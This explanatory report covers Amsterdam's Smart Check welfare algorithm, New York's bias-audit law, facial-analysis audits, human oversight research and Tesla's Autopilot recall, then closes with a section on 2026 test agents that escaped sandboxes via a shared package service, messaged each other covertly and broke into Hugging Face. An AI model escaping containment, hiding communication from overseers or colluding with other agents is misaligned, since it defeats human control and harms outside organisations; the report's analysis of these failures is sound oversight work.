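When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm meant to replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of cases with real errors. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on its results, and describe the project in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

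The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check's developers therefore chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to understand. The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes, which can reveal someone's ethnic group. The city also consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and assessed the project's effect on human rights. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the tool, one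 employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would decide on it.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project most strongly. Its objections led the city to drop several variables, including age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

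### The bias in testing and its correction

To test for bias, the city first had to define fairness. It wanted people of different backgrounds to be wrongly investigated at similar rates. That is a reasonable aim, but a tool that meets it can still be unfair by another definition.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications in one group contain serious errors, compared with 50 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a model catches 60% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. But 60% of the flags in the first group are wrong (90 of 150), compared with 76% in the second (95 of 125). An investigator therefore has less reason to suspect a flagged applicant from the second group, even though the model is equally fair to both groups by the city's standard.

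The first test, in May 2022, found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. This happened even though nationality and gender had been left out. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, and such records can contain other details that are more common in one group than another. They can also be affected by past caseworkers' prejudices.

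The city also tested its existing process for bias, which developers rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's pattern.

The developers then used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had contained meaningful errors and more weight to Western applicants with such errors. This weakens the link the model learns between errors and details common among non-Western applicants. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and the reporters confirmed this. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

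### The live pilot

The city ran the pilot from April to July 2023, according to the Algorithm Register. Nearly 1,600 real applications went through the model, and a person also reviewed each one. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage. A dash means the Pulitzer Center gives no result.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
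| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | No difference | – |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In their own analysis, the reporters found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked for bias.

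Nobody has established why the correction failed to carry over, but one of several plausible explanations is that the mix of applicants changed. Reweighting balances the results for a particular set of past cases, and that balance can disappear when the mix is different. For example, suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants with complicated records and 5% of those with simple ones. If a third of the honest applicants in each of two groups have complicated records, the model wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants in both. If that share among new applicants is a half in the first group and a fifth in the second, the same model wrongly flags 12.5% and 8%, so it is now biased against the first group.

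The past cases were also unusual because caseworkers or investigators had already chosen to look into them. The pilot used new applications, most of which would probably never have led to an investigation. The model's advantage in accuracy also disappeared, which suggests that reweighting was not the only problem and that the old and new cases differed more generally.

Chance could explain some of the result. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women with correct applications, and the model had a 10% chance of flagging each of them, the flagging rates for men and women would still differ by at least three percentage points about one time in 20. Smaller groups are even harder to check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

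### Why Amsterdam stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that had shown "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

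The pilot was useful because it revealed the problem before the model screened every applicant in the city. A developer that relied on the test results alone would have introduced a biased tool that was no better than its staff. The Algorithm Register's entry shows how easily this could happen, because it marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including that it would treat people more equally and select better than staff.

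But stopping the pilot did not reduce discrimination. The city went back to using caseworkers. Its own analysis had found their selections biased against women and Dutch nationals, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision with consequences for applicants. That seems right, although a biased caseworker affects only their own cases, and a city may reasonably want strong evidence of improvement before it applies one model to everyone.

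### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by the selection rate of the group that does best. Suppose a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is

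0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In this example, the tool would have to advance at least 320 women to reach 0.8. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. With 20 men and 20 women, selecting eight men and six women would give the same 0.75.

The law requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that employers do not have to act on a bad result. The law is therefore meant to work indirectly: applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, and employers who fear bad publicity or lawsuits could choose fairer tools.

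The employer decides whether the law applies to its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies using identical software can therefore disagree about whether the law applies, because one says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. Outsiders can rarely check how much the recruiters rely on it.

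### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for bias audits in late 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

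That 5% is not the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers the law covered. If 5% of them used covered tools, nearly all of those complied, but if half did, only about one in ten complied. The researchers call this problem "null compliance". When the students found no audit, the employer may use no such tool, believe its tool is exempt, not yet have found an auditor, have hidden the results, or have posted them where the students didn't look. When the team contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

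Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers have a strong incentive to publish only favourable results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. The maximum fine for hiding a low ratio is about $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

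Selective publication could make audit results look much better than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 employers have their tools audited and half of the tools fall below 0.8. If 40% of the employers with good results publish them and 2% of those with bad results do, the public sees 20 good audits and one bad one. About 95% of the published audits would be favourable, compared with half of all audits.

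### What the audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made a much larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. The team, led by a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. New York City kept no central list of reports, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

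More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier study, in which 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. If every report had 30 ratios, each with an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one. Some low ratios probably result from chance in small groups, so counting them is a poor way to measure how many tools discriminate.

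Missing information makes the ratios even less certain. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for at least some people. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* whose background is known, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

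*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that none of them were selected, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were. Suppose a tool selected 72 of 200 known Black applicants, or 36%, and 40% of white applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.9. With 50 unidentified applicants, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 28.8% to 48.8%, and the ratio from 0.72 to 1.22.

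With these limits, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure overstates the likely problem, because the unidentified applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool in use. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and in at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores are similar across groups on average, even if the tool is biased. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same software, so a company can post an audit that contains little information about its own applicants.

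The law's formula can also miss bias. For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer might interview only the top tenth of applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio of the shares in the top tenth is only about 0.70. The audited ratio would be above the warning level, while the ratio for the employer's selections would be below it.

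### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

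Nobody has proved those 17 possible violations, and one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The two work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and had produced about a fifth of the reports in the ACLU-led study. Their account also shows that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore couldn't find companies that had illegally published nothing, which may be the more serious violation.

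The department relied mostly on complaints but received few. The comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, says that three of the 12 calls were routed correctly, which matches the 75% failure rate that DLA Piper reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Twelve calls are a small sample, and the true share routed correctly could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, but even 57% would leave more than four in ten complaints misrouted.

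A better hotline might not produce many more complaints, because applicants often can't tell that a tool rejected them. They also see only their own result, so they can't know whether the tool rejects people like them more often.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to record complaints properly and consult the city's technology experts more often. These changes should improve its handling of known cases. But it declined the steps most likely to uncover hidden violations: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without complaints, and investigating all the possible violations the comptroller had found.

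### What changed in 2026

The department has since become larger and more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani planned to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October, the department proposed a rule that would prevent companies from escaping liability for violating the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming their technology.

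That autumn the department and two other city agencies issued a policy statement warning companies against harmful uses of algorithms, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). These changes give the department more capacity to enforce Local Law 144, but they don't show that it has done so. Its largest settlement of the year, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. Better evidence would be the number of hiring tools it has examined, or a new comparison like the comptroller's showing a smaller gap between the city's findings and those of outside reviewers.

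Since December 2025, New York State law has also explicitly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. This gives employers more reason to fix a tool with a low impact ratio, but also more reason not to publish the ratio. Federal agencies are moving in the opposite direction, after President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give such cases low priority.

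Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees about its use, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants and employees of AI use from October 2027, and employers accused of discrimination will be able to cite their own bias tests. Illinois's ban addresses discrimination more directly than New York City's law, but someone still has to discover the discriminatory effect, which may be harder without published audits.

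### Measuring discrimination itself

Even a complete set of honest audits wouldn't show whether Local Law 144 reduces discrimination, because it wouldn't compare employers in New York City with similar employers elsewhere. The available reports don't even allow a good comparison over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those 13 reused data from the same period as the earlier report.

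An employer can also comply by no longer using its tool. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That removes the tool's bias, but applicants then face human recruiters, whose selections nobody has to audit and who may also be biased, as the human decision-makers in Amsterdam were.

Researchers could measure discrimination more directly by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting race or sex. They would need about 860 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 30% and 24%, a ratio of 0.8. Sending that many to a single employer would usually be impractical, but researchers could spread them across many employers. Repeating the test over time in New York and in a city without a bias-audit law would show whether the gap between groups had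 narrowed more in New York.

### Naming biased products in public

In an earlier case, a large improvement did follow public testing. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photo. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies when they published the results. Each product was wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but more than 20% of darker-skinned women.

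Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two products. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Product | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% |

The three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first test. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in that test, still had error rates about as high as the three companies' initial rates. This suggests that the publicity mattered. However, Raji and Buolamwini tested the Amazon and Kairos products only once, so they couldn't tell whether those products had also been improving. The three named companies may also have already been working on new versions.

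The companies knew how the researchers had tested their products and may have worked towards that test. Portraits of politicians are also easier to analyse than blurred images from a security camera, so the error rates in ordinary use could have been higher. And a wrong guess about gender is only one way such products can cause harm. More accurate face analysis could even increase some harms by making it easier to monitor people whom the products had failed to recognise.

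The design still avoided several of the problems in New York. The researchers chose the products, so no company could declare itself exempt or withhold a bad result. They used the same photos both times, which made the results comparable. They also pressured the companies that built the products and could fix them. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, most of whom lease their tools and can't change the underlying model.

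A regulator could copy part of this approach by running the same set of job applications through every major hiring tool, publishing the results by product name, and repeating the test a year later with new but similar applications. This would probably require the vendors' cooperation, since hiring tools are less accessible to outsiders than the face-analysis products were. It would also miss any bias that comes from the cutoff score an employer sets or from the recruiters who read the scores.

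## Does human supervision of automated systems prevent harm?

Many laws rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. But human reviewers also make mistakes and have biases, as Amsterdam found with the caseworkers Smart Check was supposed to replace.

### What Article 14 expects of a reviewer

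Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's output and choose not to use it, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

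A human supervisor "in the loop" takes part in each decision, like a recruiter who sees a tool's recommendation before choosing an applicant. A supervisor "on the loop" watches the system work and steps in when necessary, like the driver of a partly automated car.

In both roles, a person with permission to overrule the system also has to notice that something is wrong, have information the system lacks, and have time to act on it. The permission must be usable in practice, too. A clerk who has to justify every disagreement with the software to a manager, but never an agreement, will probably stop disagreeing.

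### How review can add errors

A reviewer can also overturn correct decisions. In a hypothetical example, a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those errors but overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which creates 45 new errors. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 105.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

*r* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *r* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The more accurate the system is, the better its reviewers have to be at telling good output from bad for review to reduce errors. With an error rate of 10%, *r* has to be more than nine times as large as *w*, and with an error rate of 2%, more than 49 times as large.

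This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If a missed error could kill a patient and a mistaken correction only leads to a second scan, review can be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors.

### An experiment on hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a Joint Research Centre experiment that tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice.

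In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany completed two tasks that later stood in for job performance and loan repayment. In one, they had five minutes to solve as many sums as they could. In the other, they received a loan of about €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back to the lender.

The researchers used the results to train AI advisers that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" advisers took gender and nationality into account. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" advisers ignored both characteristics.

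That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had a fair AI adviser and 477 had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic adviser that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

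| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair adviser | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| Generic adviser | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals did not follow either adviser closely. Even when an adviser gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They therefore often rejected discriminatory advice, but they rejected fair advice just as often. The generic adviser still had enough influence to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

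Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good) rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following their adviser, whichever kind they had. Participants' preferences for certain applicants affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

The professionals had little chance to be useful reviewers in the experiment, because they had the same information about each applicant as the AI. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said people were better at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities. They may be right, but the experiment could not have shown this advantage.

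The participants also had a financial reason to accept discrimination. The generic advisers predicted performance correctly in about 92% of cases and the fair ones in 84.5%, although the researchers had no separate test data and warn that they may have overestimated how well the models would generalise. Reviewers at real companies can face a similar conflict, and those interviewed said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. But professionals may take more care over real decisions than over those in an experiment that paid them about €4 to €6 on average.

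### Selective trust

The same person can trust a machine too much in one case and too little in the next. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. A reviewer who does this will approve plausible errors and reject correct advice that surprises them. Review then adds little, because the advice changes decisions least when the officer's intuition is wrong.

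Override rates alone are hard to interpret. If reviewers overrule 10% of a system's recommendations, they may be catching its mistakes or replacing its good advice with their own prejudices. To find out, an organisation has to check the overruled cases, and preferably a sample of the accepted ones too.

### The argument that review can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green writes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He argues that requiring oversight anyway encourages governments to adopt flawed algorithms by creating a false sense of security, and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the resulting harm.

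Suppose a welfare office buys an unreliable tool and has a clerk approve each decision. When the tool wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the vendor can point out that a human made the final decision. The clerk may have had two minutes for the case and no way to check the calculation. Without the clerk, the office might have had to show that the tool was accurate before using it.

Green's second argument depends heavily on his first, because the sense of security would be justified if reviewers caught most of the serious errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine gives examples where oversight worked: operators of self-driving cars intervened in dangerous situations, child welfare experts in the UK corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, and users of ChatGPT easily spotted factual errors. In each example, the person could probably compare the output with something else, such as the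 road ahead or their own knowledge. A recruiter who sees only the data the AI used cannot make such a comparison.

The same article supports Green's view that oversight fails in many other applications, citing studies in which it did not prevent discriminatory decisions in policing, medicine and criminal sentencing. Together, these examples support requiring evidence for each use rather than a general rule for or against human review. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) likewise recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

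An organisation could test a reviewer by planting known errors among their normal cases. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%. The test would also have to count how many correct decisions the reviewer overturns. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since people who find a mistake in every fifth case are likely to stay more alert than people who see one a month. But if errors are rare, testing a reviewer on 100 of them could take a long time.

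### Which improvements have evidence behind them

Supporters of human oversight reply that better training, better interfaces and review by institutions can make it useful. The evidence that these changes work is uneven.

Showing people how an algorithm works has had disappointing results. In an experiment by the researchers who wrote the Parliament Magazine article, people received an explanation of the algorithm and worked with it over several rounds, but still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations. In the hiring and lending experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade. Participants could see the discrimination and still gave the generic adviser as much weight as the fair one. But everyone with an AI adviser saw these explanations, so the experiment can't rule out that they helped a little.

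General work experience did not solve the problem either. More than half of the professionals often used decision-support software at work, and 44% had over five years' experience. Specific training might still help. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and nobody in the experiment received any.

Replacing the generic adviser with the fair one removed the gender bias, though not the nationality bias. Because this benefit came from improving the tool rather than its human supervision, it supports Green's concern that a reviewer can distract from the more important task of fixing the algorithm.

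Gaudeul and colleagues recommend moving from individual reviewers to a wider system of oversight, in which employers would examine overrides for bias, give reviewers feedback on their decisions, and measure results both before and after human intervention. EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. These recommendations fit the results, but they come from interviews and workshops, and the experiment did not test them. Measuring final decisions would at least show whether the person and machine together produce biased decisions, which a test of the AI alone would miss.

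### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Partly automated cars are harder to supervise because drivers may have only seconds to notice a problem and react. Tesla's Autopilot steers automatically and adjusts the car's speed to traffic, but the driver must pay full attention throughout.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a role (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads. Tesla acknowledged in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

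Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update with five parts. The table lists each part with any related concern from NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company. A dash means the letter contains no concern specific to that part.

| Problem | Change | NHTSA's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting that also switches off cruise control, so the car slows down noticeably | Off by default on cars already sold, and drivers can change it while driving |
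| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls, such as lights | – |
| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as they switch Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive this was |
| Drivers may stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera is available | – |
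| Drivers may miss warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | – |

The update had reached 98.8% of cars by January 2026 (2,007,492 of 2,031,220), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure use of the optional setting, because a car counted as remedied even if its owner had never switched the setting on.

### Why the regulator questioned the remedy

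NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into the remedy on 25 April 2024. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and in six, it went out of control on a slippery road. In five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while cruise control stayed on, a problem the optional setting was supposed to address.

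NHTSA had also tested the warnings with the cabin camera covered. It could not identify any difference in when the warnings began between cars with the update and cars without it. This directly tests whether the measure resists evasion, but it covers only one trick and does not show how often drivers use it.

The regulator also asked why Tesla had left two related software changes out of the recall, one of them meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning. Such changes make it harder to evaluate the remedy, because a fall in crashes could result from them or from the remedy. Koopman, a vehicle-safety expert, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had gone into proving that the remedy would improve safety.

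In September 2026, a member of Congress asked for action after NBC News found 43 videos, 17 of them from that year, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. The videos suggest that some drivers can still get past the attention checks, but they don't show how many. Some of the videos may show Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system.

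Claims Journal mentions the 2023 recall but gives no outcome for the inquiry into it. It describes two separate investigations of Full Self-Driving, which also requires an attentive driver. One, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations and crashes. NHTSA escalated the other in March 2026 because the system may fail to warn drivers when visibility is poor.

Fixing an automated system may be easier than keeping its supervisor alert. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of a feature that lets Tesla owners move their cars around a car park by phone while watching them. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that cars had hit gates and parked vehicles, often when the user had a limited view. Tesla's updates improved the car's detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. But NHTSA closed the case partly because the incidents were rare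 and minor, so its decision doesn't show that the updates worked. NHTSA also stressed that it had not found the feature free of defects.

### Counting crashes and miles

The 20 crashes show that the Autopilot update did not prevent every crash. To find out whether it prevented any, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven, so it asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with Autopilot on and the update installed, with Autopilot on but no update, and with Autopilot off.

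In an invented example, cars using Autopilot have 40 crashes in 500 million miles before an update and 20 in 400 million miles after it. The crash rate falls by 37.5%, from 8 to 5 per 100 million miles. With so few crashes, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 63% reduction to a 7% increase. With ten times as many crashes and miles, it would run from a 47% reduction to a 26% reduction.

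The weekly figures also let researchers compare the crash rates of cars with and without the update in the same week, when both groups drive in the same weather and season. The comparison would be best in the first weeks, before nearly all cars had the update. Even then, owners who installed it late might drive differently from those who installed it immediately. The distance driven with Autopilot off helps show whether Tesla drivers were becoming safer for other reasons.

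Even if the crash rate with Autopilot on is lower, some crashes may have shifted to driving without it. Drivers suspended from Autopilot have to steer for themselves, and others may switch to Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA excluded from its crash and distance figures. NHTSA did ask which cars had ever had Full Self-Driving and when, so it could at least look for a shift to that system.

In the letter, NHTSA asked how many cars had the optional setting switched on each week, how many attention warnings drivers received, when Tesla suspended drivers, and whether the company had predicted how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. If crashes had not declined, the answers could help show whether drivers had ignored the warnings or never received them.

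Most AI safeguards aren't tested like this. Carmakers must report certain crashes to the regulator, so the evidence doesn't depend on victims knowing whom to complain to. The cars also record how far they travel with the automated system on. An equivalent for chatbots would require developers to report serious incidents and how many conversations took place with and without each safeguard. Even then, an injury after a conversation would be harder to detect and attribute than a car crash.

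Crash reports have limits too. In this inquiry, a crash counted if Autopilot was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, whether or not it caused the crash. Outsiders may also see only part of a report. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Missouri. Tesla's filing confirmed that driver assistance was on, but it was partly redacted. The regulator can demand the missing details, but independent researchers who want to check its conclusions usually can't.

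## Why did measures meant to contain AI agents fail in 2026?

An AI agent can work for hours without a person watching each step, so developers test their most capable agents in isolated environments called sandboxes, where an agent can try to break into a computer system without harming a real one. In 2026, agents from several developers got out of their sandboxes and into the systems of real organisations while trying to complete a test. Nobody was attacking these agents, unlike those in the public competition, which people attacked to make them break their rules.

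### What OpenAI relied on

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked on isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access or any approved way to contact each other. They could use one shared service inside OpenAI's network to fetch software packages from the internet.

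OpenAI had tested this sandbox and thought a controlled package service was safer than letting agents contact public websites. It had isolated the agents but not the service they shared, which had internet access and contained flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. Agents used the service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

The company had also switched off most of its other safeguards, including its classifiers, to measure the models' full abilities. The sandbox therefore had to stop whatever the agents tried.

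### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

The table follows the timeline in a technical report by OpenAI.

| 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
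| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashed the package service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July |

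Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that stopped them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and disclosed it five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

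The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of these warnings because the monitoring worked, and the people who investigated connected the activity to the right test. But a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so such an alert is easy to dismiss.

The rebuilt package service was the first remedy to fail. OpenAI had blocked the known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and restricted what agents could request. The new service came online early on 6 July, but less than 48 hours later agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through it. The repair also did not change the agents. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages, and OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

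### How 1,200 agents came to cooperate

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

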